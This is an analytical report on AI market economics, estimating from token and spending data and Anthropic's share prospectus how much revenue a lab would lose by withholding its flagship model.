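Most of the work on OpenRouter doesn't need the best model. In December 2025, about 90% of tokens went to models that scored below 0.6 on an index that combines test results, while the top model scored over 0.7. The average score of the models used was highest for programming, at 0.51, and lowest for translation, at 0.32.

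Still, the score of the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average price per token stayed fairly level. As a given level of quality became cheaper, developers bought better models instead of spending less per token. A lab could withhold its flagship from these customers for some months and lose little revenue, but it would have to keep improving the models it sold them.

### Do users stay with the first model that works?

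Aubakirova and colleagues also tracked how many of a model's new users each month kept using it in later months. About 40% of the people who started with Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later. People who started using these models in later months left much faster. GPT-4o mini retained only one group of users well, those who started in its launch month, July 2024.

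The proposed explanation is a "Glass Slipper" effect. Developers have problems that no existing model can solve, and they try each new model on them. When a model solves one, they build their systems around it and have little reason to switch. If this is right, a lab that withholds the first model able to do some valuable job could permanently lose the customers who need that job done, because a rival will release such a model first and the customers will stay with the rival.

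The evidence for this is thin. The team couldn't read the requests, so they don't know what problems the loyal users had or whether earlier models had failed at them. People who try a model in its first weeks may simply be more enthusiastic than those who come later. The June group for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an awkward example, because OpenRouter had offered an experimental version since about the end of March.

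The figures also track models rather than labs, so a developer who moved from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts as lost even though Anthropic kept the revenue. Gemini 2.0 Flash never had a loyal group, though it was one of the most used models in the data set.

### From 80% of tokens to 23%

A lab that withholds its best model can do least about open-weight rivals, because no company can take those models off the market once they are released. In 2025 they seemed to pose little threat. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80% of OpenRouter's tokens on average, at about six times the price of open ones. Closed models led by only about 10% on the main tests, and open models caught up within three to six months.

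Some customers paid for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored better on the tests. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving those customers to open models would have saved $24.8 billion across the market in 2025. They scaled that figure up from a site with just under 1% of the market and assumed that test scores capture everything buyers care about, so it is better read as a measure of how much the scores leave out. Switching costs, brand loyalty, distrust of foreign models and ignorance could all contribute to these choices, and the study can't separate their effects.

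The pattern had changed a year later. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a study by an economist at Italy's central bank, gives weekly token counts for the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All use (trillion tokens) | Four US labs' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
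| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

In the first half of 2026, use of the four labs' models nearly tripled, and use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold. Total use was already growing rapidly by the spring. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a weekly total of 27 trillion tokens in March and links the growth to agents, which use far more tokens than a chat does.

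The fall from 80% to 23% overstates the change because the two figures cover different sets of models. Nagle and Yue counted every closed model, while Taboga counted closed models from only four companies. The 64% and 62% in the table are the fair comparison for the 23%.

Share of tokens also differs from share of spending. Closed models had 80% of tokens in 2025 at six times the price of open models, which gave them 0.8 × 6 / (0.8 × 6 + 0.2) = 96% of spending and matches what Nagle and Yue observed. If the four labs still charged six times as much as everyone else in July 2026, their 23% of tokens would have been about 64% of spending. At three times the price, it would have been 47%. The true price ratio for that month isn't public. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a 2026 Mozilla report in which open models have 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue, but those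 shares are the same as the 2025 ones and hard to reconcile with the July count.

The four labs' revenue from OpenRouter probably still rose in those six months, since their average price would have had to fall by 65% to cancel the growth in usage. They lost a share of the growth, but they might never have had some of it anyway, because agents that use millions of cheap tokens might not exist at Claude's prices.

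Some customers did leave, though. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Customers who stayed in 2025 despite a sixfold price gap would not necessarily stay in 2026.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the frontier. According to Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, Kimi K3 was the third competitive model in eight days, after Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and SpaceX's Grok 4.5, and the three had started a price war.

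Kimi K3 wasn't especially cheap. It cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, more than five times as much as DeepSeek's R1 eighteen months earlier. It also used about twice as many output tokens as the median model on tests by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Those tests cost $2,437 to run on Kimi K3, $3,443 on GPT-5.6 Sol, $3,753 on Claude Opus 4.8 and $5,631 on Claude Fable 5, but only $640 on Grok 4.5, a somewhat weaker model.

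Kimi K3 came third on overall score, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had been withholding Fable 5 that week, Opus 4.8 would have been the best model it could sell. Moonshot's K3 offered about the same score for 35% less, and its weights were due for public release. But K3 was slower, at 33 tokens a second against 58 for Opus 4.8, and new customers might not have been able to subscribe, because within days Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and paused new subscriptions.

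How much use Kimi K3 took from other models is unclear. Taboga's July count covers a week that began four days after the release, and the previous count dates from January. Much of the shift to open models came before the release, since by Mozilla's figures use of the most popular ones rose by over 90% in June alone. Moonshot's shortage of chips also limited how much use K3 could take from other models at first.

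The effect on prices is just as hard to isolate. OpenAI's August cut brought GPT-5.6 Sol closer to Kimi K3's price, but Grok 4.5 was cheaper still at $2/$6, and OpenAI was about to launch Astra.

Investors seem to have thought that other Chinese labs would suffer most. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in Zhipu AI fell 35% and shares in MiniMax fell 17%, while futures tied to Anthropic and OpenAI fell 2% and 5%. Those futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, and a lot of other news moved markets that week. Taboga thinks labs with an established product, many customers and plenty of computing capacity can withstand competition from a new rival better than labs that sell little besides a model.

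Anthropic also responded to Kimi K3 with a better model, releasing Claude Opus 5 a few days later and returning to the top of the Artificial Analysis ranking. Some commentators suspect that US labs hold back finished models to release when a rival launches a strong one. Taboga finds the timing consistent with this but knows of no public evidence for it. If labs do this, a withheld model has some value as insurance, but the lab gets that value only by releasing it.

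### Who isn't on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many of them at young companies, and programming and role-play make up an outsized share of their usage. Its figures leave out ChatGPT and all other subscriptions, the popular coding tool Cursor, companies that buy directly from a lab or through a cloud provider, and people who run open models on their own machines. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue therefore comes from customers OpenRouter can't observe, though some of them appear in the spending data that Ramp and Vercel publish.

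Larger companies seem to switch between models less. Demirer and colleagues studied individual firms' use of Azure up to June 2025 and found that the share using more than one model in a month had risen from about 25% to nearly 50% in two years. Most of those firms still gave over 90% of their work to a single model. On OpenRouter, by contrast, Fradkin found that the coding apps Cline and Roo Code each sent large amounts of work to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. But each app combines the choices of thousands of people, who may each have a settled favourite.

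Azure's customers also had fewer models to choose from, because OpenAI's were the only widely used closed models Azure offered at the time. Their loyalty to one model may be weak evidence of what they would have done if Claude and Gemini had also been available there.

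## Claude Fable 5 against the cheaper Opus 5 in company spending

Ramp provides corporate cards to American businesses and sells software that tracks their spending on AI tokens. Its records for July 2026 are the most direct public evidence of how much a flagship model adds to a lab's sales. Anthropic launched its flagship, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, withdrew it three days later because of a US export-control order, and put it back on sale on 1 July.

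According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Fable made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month back, and 11.4% of the money they spent on Anthropic's models. The other models had 94% of the tokens and 88.6% of the money, so the average price of a Fable token, relative to the average for the rest of the range, was

(11.4 / 6) ÷ (88.6 / 94) ≈ 2.0

Opus 4.8 had exactly half Fable's list price and Anthropic also sells cheaper models than Opus, so a higher ratio would have been no surprise. Probably most of the other money went on Opus. The software developer Willison (2026) copied out Ramp's July breakdown by model, in which Opus 4.8 has 28.0% of Anthropic spending and no other model has more than 8.3%. (Fable has 8.0% in that list, but the ten entries add up to only 63%, so the 8.0% and the 11.4% probably have different denominators.)

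If Anthropic had withheld Fable in July and Fable's users had sent the same tokens to Opus 4.8, Anthropic would have lost half of the 11.4%, or a little under 6% of its revenue from these businesses. It would have lost the full 11.4% only if those users had taken all that work to a rival or stopped doing it.

Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, concluded that Fable had revealed an upper limit on what businesses will pay for AI. Kharazian compared Fable with OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens and 23% of spending on OpenAI in the same data, and brought in about a third more money than Fable. But Sol's list price was close to that of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next model down, and a flagship at that price naturally gets more of the everyday work. The share of revenue a lab risks by withholding its flagship therefore depends partly on how much more it charges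 for that model than for the rest of its range.

### Opus 5 at half the price

On 24 July Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at half Fable's list price. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable and better at many tasks. By then, Fable had been on sale for a total of only 27 days.

Within a month, businesses were spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable, Hammond (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, using Ramp's data. Opus 5 may have taken the lead almost immediately. In Willison's list, it has 3.5% of July's spending from eight days on sale, or about 0.44% a day, while Fable has 8.0% from 31 days, or about 0.26% a day.

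Fable's share hardly moved, though. It was 11.4% in July, and Hammond puts it at about 11% in late August. Most of the spending on Opus 5 seems to have come from people who had been using Opus 4.8. The same thing happened among customers of Vantage, a company that tracks cloud and AI bills. In Vantage's *Model index* (2026), Opus 5 rose from fifth in spending in July to first in the first half of August, Opus 4.8 fell from first to third, and Fable stayed second.

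Customers who still bought Fable in August could have bought a model of similar quality for half the price, so many of them presumably had work for which the small difference in quality mattered. They are a small group by Ramp's count, but if a lab withheld its flagship, they would be less satisfied with the next-best model than the average customer would be.

Analysts and investors told Hammond that the main obstacles were Fable's price and the fact that older models can do most of what businesses need. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," said Miles Clements of Accel, a venture capital firm that has invested close to $1 billion in Anthropic. Kharazian also blamed data retention rules the US government had imposed on Fable. A flagship without such rules might have sold better, so 11% could be low for flagships in general.

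### A fifth of Anthropic's spending on Vercel, a third on Vantage

Vercel, a web hosting company, runs AI Gateway, a service much like OpenRouter. Fable accounted for 13.2% of all spending on the gateway in July, second only to Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Anthropic received 65.1% of gateway spending, so Fable's share of spending on Anthropic was 13.2 / 65.1, or about 20%. This is the figure to compare with Ramp's 11.4%, which is also a share of spending on Anthropic.

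Vantage's figure is higher still. Fable accounted for 28.4% of all spending in Vantage's data in the first two weeks of August, which is about a third of the spending on the Claude models in Vantage's top ten.

| Sample | Period | How it measures spending | Fable 5's share of Anthropic spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | July 2026 | Businesses' spending on tokens, from Ramp's tracking software | 11% |
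| Vercel | July 2026 | Requests through the gateway, valued at list price | 20% |
| Vantage | 1–14 August 2026 | Spending by individual developers | 33% |

If all of Fable's users had used the same number of tokens on a model at half the price, Anthropic would have lost about 6%, 10% or 17% of its revenue from these customers, depending on the sample.

The samples differ mainly in which customers they cover. Hammond describes Ramp's data as coming from 70,000 companies, but the breakdown by model covers only the companies that use Ramp's token-tracking product. Ramp says this group is somewhat more technical than its usual sample, and that Fable's true share is therefore probably even lower. Vercel's customers are developers with software in production, and coding agents are their largest use by tokens. Vantage's sample leans heavily towards Claude, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for only 5.7%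 of its spending.

Vercel calculates spending from list prices. If Anthropic discounted every Claude model by the same percentage, Fable's share of Anthropic spending would not change. But if Anthropic gave bigger discounts than its rivals, the 65.1% figure for its share of spending across the whole gateway would be too high.

Vantage also counted 3,224 developers who used Fable and 10,570 who used Opus 5. Vantage's *Spend index* (2026) reports that 25,944 developers spent an average of $149.98 each over the same two weeks, or about $3.9 million in total. If both pages cover the same developers, Fable users spent about $340 each on Fable, on average, and Opus 5 users spent about $116 each on Opus 5.

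Revenue is just as concentrated among companies. The top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, according to Fortune (2026), citing Ramp's figures. A lab that withheld its flagship could therefore lose a lot of revenue if a few very large customers cared about it, even if it lost little from the typical company.

None of the three samples includes people who subscribe to Claude for themselves, and none can show what Fable's buyers would have done without it. Vercel's monthly totals can't show this either, because Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway changes too much from month to month for other reasons. That share was 65.1% in July. It would have been 62.6% if Fable's buyers had moved the same work to Opus at half the price, and 55.6% if they had moved it to a rival at that price. In June, when Fable was available for only four days,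 the actual share was 61%, which would fit a mixture of the two. But Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) puts the share at 65% in May, before anyone could buy Fable.

The gateway data show that demand for Fable levelled off early. In its first four days, Fable drew 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8. When it came back in July, its daily volume was almost exactly the same as before, even though nine in ten of the teams using it had not used it before.

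### Sending only the hard jobs to the flagship

One reason for a plateau like this is routing, or choosing a model separately for each job. A company can set fixed rules, such as sending email summaries to a cheap model and changes to the billing code to an expensive one. It can use software that reads each request and picks a model. Or it can try the cheap model first and send the job to the expensive one only if the answer fails a check.

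The arithmetic of trying the cheap model first is simple. If an attempt costs c on the cheap model and C on the flagship, and the cheap model succeeds with probability p, then

average cost per job = c + (1 − p) × C

The typical agent task that Rolfes used costs $0.60 on Opus 4.8 and $1.20 on Fable 5. If Opus gets 90% of tasks right, a company that tries it first and sends the failures to Fable pays an average of $0.72 a task, 40% less than if it sent everything to Fable. Fable then gets 17% of the spending. If Opus gets 94% right, Fable's share drops to about 6% of the tokens and 11% of the spending, almost exactly what Ramp found. Many other habits would produce the same shares, and few companies are likely to work exactly this way. Still, the example shows how the best model on the market can be useful to every customer and bring in only about 11% of the revenue.

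The method needs a quick and reliable way to check the model's work. Programmers often have one because they can run tests on the code. A lawyer who must read a whole memo to find out whether it is wrong may do better to pay for the flagship from the start.

Companies on Vercel's gateway seem to divide their work by difficulty. In coding, DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens in July, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. Back-office agents, whose mistakes can be expensive, used 5% of the gateway's tokens in June but accounted for 14% of its spending. The mix of models also changes quickly. Three in five teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July changed at least a quarter of their mix. The average price per token fell by 13.6% in July, and Vercel attributes the whole fall to customers choosing cheaper models. In August, Databricks,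 which runs a similar gateway for large companies, introduced a feature that automatically picks a model for each coding task.

If a lab withholds its flagship, routing puts more of its revenue from hard jobs at risk but less of its revenue from routine work. The jobs that reach Fable are mostly ones that Opus has failed or that somebody expects it to fail. If Fable disappeared, sending them to Opus at half the price wouldn't help much, and a customer with a router would probably try OpenAI's best model next. The routine work could stay on Opus, because a router can call two labs as easily as one. In the terms used earlier, routing raises the switching loss on each hard job and weakens the halo that ties the easy jobs to it.

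Anthropic has less easy work to lose because customers who want very cheap tokens already buy them elsewhere. Its cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, costs just over two-thirds of the gateway's average price per token, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs a sixteenth of the average. Anthropic's 65.1% share of spending came from only 30% of the tokens.

### Spending from August to November

Ramp's next update, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), seemed to show businesses moving away from expensive models. The combined share of tokens going to Opus, Fable and Sol, which Ramp groups as frontier models, fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by early September. Some companies had made a cheaper model the default for all their staff. Among the top 1% of spenders, median monthly spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August, to $7,205, though Ramp notes that many engineers are on holiday then and that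 OpenAI and Anthropic had both cut prices.

By October the retreat looked much less serious. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, puts spending by the top 1% at $10,200 per employee. Opus, Fable, Sol and OpenAI's new Astra made up 69.5% of spending, up from 67.7% the month before. Fable 5.1 was on sale by then, but the combined figure doesn't show its share separately, and a company that replaced it with Opus 5.5 would still count in the same category. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, after the period Kharazian covers.

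That category is useful for studying withholding because it includes both the flagships and the models a lab would sell instead. Businesses on Ramp put more than two-thirds of their AI model spending into models at or just below the top. Evidence from July and August suggests that Anthropic's share of that spending goes mostly to Opus.

Customer support, the newest source of demand, may depend even less on the flagship. In October, support teams accounted for 13.3% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian thinks their work is well suited to cheaper and faster models. Engineering teams still accounted for 72%.

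Open-weight models kept gaining share on Vercel's gateway. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they had 11% of tokens in April, 36% in July and 56% in August, their first monthly majority. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) puts their share of spending in August at only 14%. Based on token and spending shares, a closed-model token cost on average about six times as much as an open-model token in July and nearly eight times as much in August. The July ratio matches the one Nagle and Yue found on OpenRouter in 2025.

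In July, nearly all of the open models' extra revenue came from Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. Both do long agent tasks and cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek. Vercel judges that the demand for K3 was mostly new, since use of Moonshot's older models fell only slightly, but that is little evidence of whether K3 took work from Claude. Open models are much less common among Ramp's customers. In August, only 6.4% of the Ramp businesses that spend money on AI used a platform that offers open models.

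### How quickly a cheaper model catches up

Opus 5 arrived six and a half weeks after Fable 5. OpenAI took eleven weeks to follow GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November. Artificial Analysis found that Sol matched Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. Sol's list price is a fifth of Astra's launch price, which alone would reduce the cost per task to 20%. If Artificial Analysis used those prices, the rest of the saving came from Sol using about a quarter less billable work per task.

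Cheaper models are also improving, but they haven't caught up. The investor Tunguz (2026) looked at the models that handled about 80% of the identifiable tokens on OpenRouter in the week of 10 August. Weighted by use, they scored about 77% as high as the best model available and cost around $0.50 per million tokens, a fortieth of Tunguz's figure for Fable 5. The best open-weight model averaged 47.5% of the top score in the first thirteen weeks of the comparison and 70.9% in the last thirteen. For work that needs the last few points, a model that scores three-quarters as high may be worth much less than three-quarters as much, which is presumably why Fable 5 had buyers at all.

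Customers move to new models quickly. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* that models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks. If that means a model's share of traffic halves every six weeks, a model left unimproved for half a year would keep about 5% of its starting share. Much of the traffic goes to the same lab's newer models, as it did from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so a lab can keep some of that revenue, but only if it keeps releasing models.

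A lab that withholds its flagship model to protect the weights can still sell a cheaper one. It could have kept Fable 5 in a sealed building and sold Opus 5 from ordinary data centres, giving up the flagship's premium for the six and a half weeks between the two models, plus whatever the most demanding customers would have gone on paying. This is harder for a lab that withholds a model because its abilities are dangerous. Once a cheaper model can do the same dangerous things, the lab has to withhold that one too, or sell it with those abilities removed or blocked, which puts more revenue at risk than the flagship's 11% or 20%.

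## Anthropic's share prospectus: how easily business customers can leave

Data from Ramp and Vercel show what companies spent on each Claude model last month, but not what they have committed to spend next year. A lab considering withholding its best model needs to know this, because customers with binding contracts can't move all their spending as soon as a rival pulls ahead. The fullest public evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and added its results for July to September in an amendment on 2 November.

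### Who pays Anthropic, and on what terms

Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage fees. These brought in about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or roughly 80% of revenue, according to Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended filing, reports that usage made up 79% of revenue over the first nine months and subscriptions the other 21%.

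Much of this revenue comes from customers with no long-term commitment, who can often cut their use or end the contract with limited or no notice. The clinic software firm in the earlier example moved $30,000 a month of programming work to a rival within weeks. On terms like these, it could have done so by sending the lab fewer tokens, without canceling anything.

More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to 30 September. Sacra puts their combined spending at $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue for that year, an average of about $2.2 million each. The remaining 26% came from some 40 million smaller customers, who spent roughly $230 each, close to the price of a year on a $20-a-month plan. More than 1,900 customers spent at least $1 million, and about 250 of those spent at least $10 million, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to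 go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none reached 10%. They spent an average of about $1.7 billion each. If one of them left, Anthropic would lose about 5% of its revenue. That is nearly as much as it would have lost, based on Ramp's July figures, by withholding Fable 5 and moving all of that model's users to Opus. So a lab that wants to withhold a model should probably start by asking its few largest customers what they would do.

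### Eleven weeks of committed revenue

Anthropic has been trying to make it harder for business customers to leave. Herrera and Kahn report that it increasingly offers them cheaper tokens in return for multi-year, non-cancellable contracts with a minimum spend.

In the clinic example, the firm cut its monthly payments to the lab from $100,000 to $50,000 after the rival's release. If it had signed a contract like this with a minimum of $80,000 a month, it would have owed that amount whether or not it used the tokens, so it would have had little reason to move more than $20,000 of work. The lab would then lose much less revenue by withholding its strongest model until the contract ran out, although the discount would offset some of that benefit.

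Anthropic's accounts list the revenue it has secured in this way as remaining performance obligations. The figure combines deferred revenue, which is money customers have paid for services they haven't yet received, with amounts still to come under contracts they can't cancel (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026). Herrera and Kahn give a total of $10.8 billion for the end of June, and Sacra gives $13.8 billion for the end of September.

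Those amounts are small relative to Anthropic's revenue. At its third-quarter rate, $13.8 billion is about 75 days of revenue, down from about 85 days for the June figure at the second-quarter rate. Committed revenue grew by 28% in those three months while quarterly revenue grew by 47%, so Anthropic's customers were less bound by contract in September than in June, despite the push for longer contracts. The commitments may also be spread over several years, in which case they cover even less of any one quarter's revenue.

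*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by the end of October Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing. Sacra puts the part due within twelve months of 30 September at $69.8 billion, five times everything Anthropic's customers had committed to pay. If withholding a model drove business away, Anthropic would lose the revenue but still owe most of this money, even if it used the idle chips for research.

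### What a retention rate of 900% can hide

One figure in the prospectus seems to suggest that customers hardly ever leave. Anthropic gives its net revenue retention as approximately 900%. The usual definition is

net revenue retention = (revenue now from customers who were already buying a year ago) / (revenue from those same customers a year ago)

The calculation ignores new customers and counts those who have left as spending nothing. Companies differ in the period they use and which customers they include, but 900% means that last year's customers now spend, on average, nine times as much as they did then.

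We can learn very little about departures from this retention rate. If 100 customers each paid $10,000 a month last year, they paid $1 million a month in total. If 20 then left and the other 80 raised their spending to $112,500 a month each, the group would now pay $9 million a month. The lab would report a retention rate of 900% despite losing a fifth of its customers. Gross revenue retention, which counts cuts and departures but ignores increases, would be 80%.

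The 900% retention rate is more useful for seeing where growth came from. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times what it had been a year earlier. If existing customers were spending nine times as much, they supplied about 73% of the total, and customers who joined during the year supplied the rest. This assumes that the retention rate covers all customers and compares the same two periods. Most of Anthropic's growth probably came from companies that already used Claude and increased their use of it.

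A competitor can take revenue of that kind without any customer leaving. A company that planned to triple its use of Claude might only double it, give the rest to OpenAI, and still count as a customer with a retention rate of 200%. OpenRouter's 2025 market shares showed the same pattern, as Anthropic appeared to lose new work more than existing work. The retention rate also reacts slowly because it is an annual comparison. Anthropic's revenue had already grown more than eightfold by the second quarter, so a bad summer would barely change the rate.

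### What buyers say about changing supplier

In November 2025 Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Menlo put Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40%, up from 12% in 2023, and its share of spending on coding at 54%.

Menlo has an interest in a flattering result, and its survey predates 2026. But the results imply that all other suppliers' combined share fell from 88% to 60% in two years. Those suppliers may still have earned more, because the market was growing so fast. Even so, companies were willing to give a large part of their new spending to a different lab, and Anthropic could lose business the same way.

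Buyers who spoke to reporters in June 2026 seemed reluctant to commit to one lab. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, Michael Levine, finance chief of the digital asset company Fireblocks, rules out making "a three- or five-year bet" on AI because any lab could jump ahead of the others. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models existential. Two executives aren't a representative sample, but Levine's reasoning would explain why committed revenue isn't keeping pace with sales. The buyers who most expect another lab to take the lead have the most reason to refuse a long contract, and they are also the buyers a lab would most want to sign before withholding a model.

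Cost came up more often than capability. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A consultant also told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. If the story is accurate, that mistake equaled about 4% of what Anthropic earned in the second quarter. Because these customers pay by usage, such income can disappear as quickly as it arrives once a customer notices the spending.

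PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' note from June, takes the opposite view. It estimates that a lead on benchmark tests has a half-life of six to twelve months but argues that switching costs last longer. Companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into their compliance procedures and the automated systems that test and release their software, and replacing the model doesn't undo that work.

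Both accounts can be true, since contracts are only one reason customers stay. Most companies on Azure stuck with one model although they were free to use several, while many teams on Vercel's gateway changed their mix of models within a month. Integration probably helps a lab keep customers like PitchBook's for some months longer. It does less to help the lab win new projects, where nothing has been integrated yet, and those projects matter a great deal to a lab whose revenue grows twelvefold in a year.

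Customers also leave for reasons unrelated to which model is best. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched Claude for Legal and became a competitor. A lab that withheld its strongest model from customers while using it in its own products might provoke the same reaction.

### What Anthropic tells investors about rivals and safeguards

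About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages are risk factors, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies list every danger they can think of, partly because investors can sue over one they left out, so a warning is only weak evidence that Anthropic expects the danger to occur.

Anthropic's warning about competitors is unusually specific, though. In the reading of Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of the business plan is to have AI do more and more of the research that produces better AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. (It also won't slow down alone.)

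Taken at face value, this argument supports having the strongest model more than it supports selling it. A model that only Anthropic's researchers can use speeds up their work as much as one on general sale, and possibly more, since customers aren't competing for the same chips. Withholding the model would leave Anthropic with less money for its next round of computing. But it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could have covered a shortfall of several billion dollars for a while.

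Before the filing, Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* told investors to look for signs that stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. Sacra now lists delayed releases and limits on deployment among Anthropic's risks but gives no figure for either.

The amended filing does show how much revenue comes from customers that Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. They brought in 5% to 7% of revenue, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Anthropic doesn't predict that it will lose all of this money, but it warns investors that stricter enforcement may slow its growth. If Ramp's customers are typical and had all stayed with Opus, a loss at the top of that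 range would be slightly bigger than the one Anthropic would have taken on Fable in July.

Shareholders would also find it hard to force a release. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to weigh their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Pressure to sell the strongest model would therefore come mainly from customers, computing bills and the founders' own judgement, although nothing in these arrangements obliges Anthropic to withhold it.

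### Growth slowed from 144% to 47%

Anthropic's sales growth fell sharply in the third quarter of 2026, and some observers blame its models. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Anthropic's models were less useful in practice than its rivals' for a while. If falling behind for a few months can slow sales growth that much, a lab that withholds its flagship model should expect a similar slowdown.

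The quarterly figures need careful reading before anyone blames the models for them. The figures for the second and third quarters of 2026 come from the amended filing, and the first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second quarter. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is Sacra's total for that year minus the total for the first nine months.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Revenue added |
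|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% | $0.66 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% | $2.69 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | $6.82 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | $5.40 billion |

Growth of 47% looks poor only when compared with the previous two quarters. It is almost the same as Anthropic's growth at the end of 2025, when the company was an eighth of the size. Another quarter of 144% growth would have required $28.2 billion of revenue. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus that it didn't expect growth to continue at comparable rates.

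Part of the fall in growth from 144% comes from the much higher starting point. If Anthropic had added $6.82 billion again, as it did in the spring, growth would still have dropped to 59%. It actually added $5.40 billion. It is more reasonable to look for an explanation of the $1.42 billion difference than of the whole drop, although a company's revenue need not grow by the same amount each period.

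Anthropic also seems to have beaten its own forecasts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, the company had told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter and run-rate revenue above $50 billion by the end of July. Second-quarter revenue was 6% above its forecast, and third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $67.8 billion a year.

### GPT-6 Astra came too late to explain it

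OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale on 3 September, so Anthropic competed with it for only 28 of the quarter's 92 days.

The timing undermines this explanation more than the 28 days suggest. A quarter's revenue is the total for three months, so comparing two quarters roughly compares sales at their midpoints. The 47% is therefore mostly growth between mid-May and mid-August, before anyone could buy Astra. By the same rough method, Anthropic's revenue grew about 35% a month from mid-February to mid-May and about 14% a month from mid-May to mid-August.

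We can still put a limit on how much revenue Astra could have cost Anthropic. If Anthropic's sales were the same every day, they came to about $5.2 billion from 3 September to the end of the quarter. If Astra took a tenth of what Anthropic would otherwise have sold in those weeks, the loss would be about $570 million, and if it took a fifth, $1.29 billion. The table adds these amounts back, along with the $600 million that Anthropic says it gave up in lower prices.

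| Assumption | Third-quarter revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | $16.96 billion | 47% |
| Without the price reductions | $17.56 billion | 52% |
| Astra took 10% of sales from 3 September | $17.53 billion | 52% |
| Astra took 20% of sales from 3 September | $18.25 billion | 58% |
| No price reductions, and Astra took 20% | $18.85 billion | 63% |

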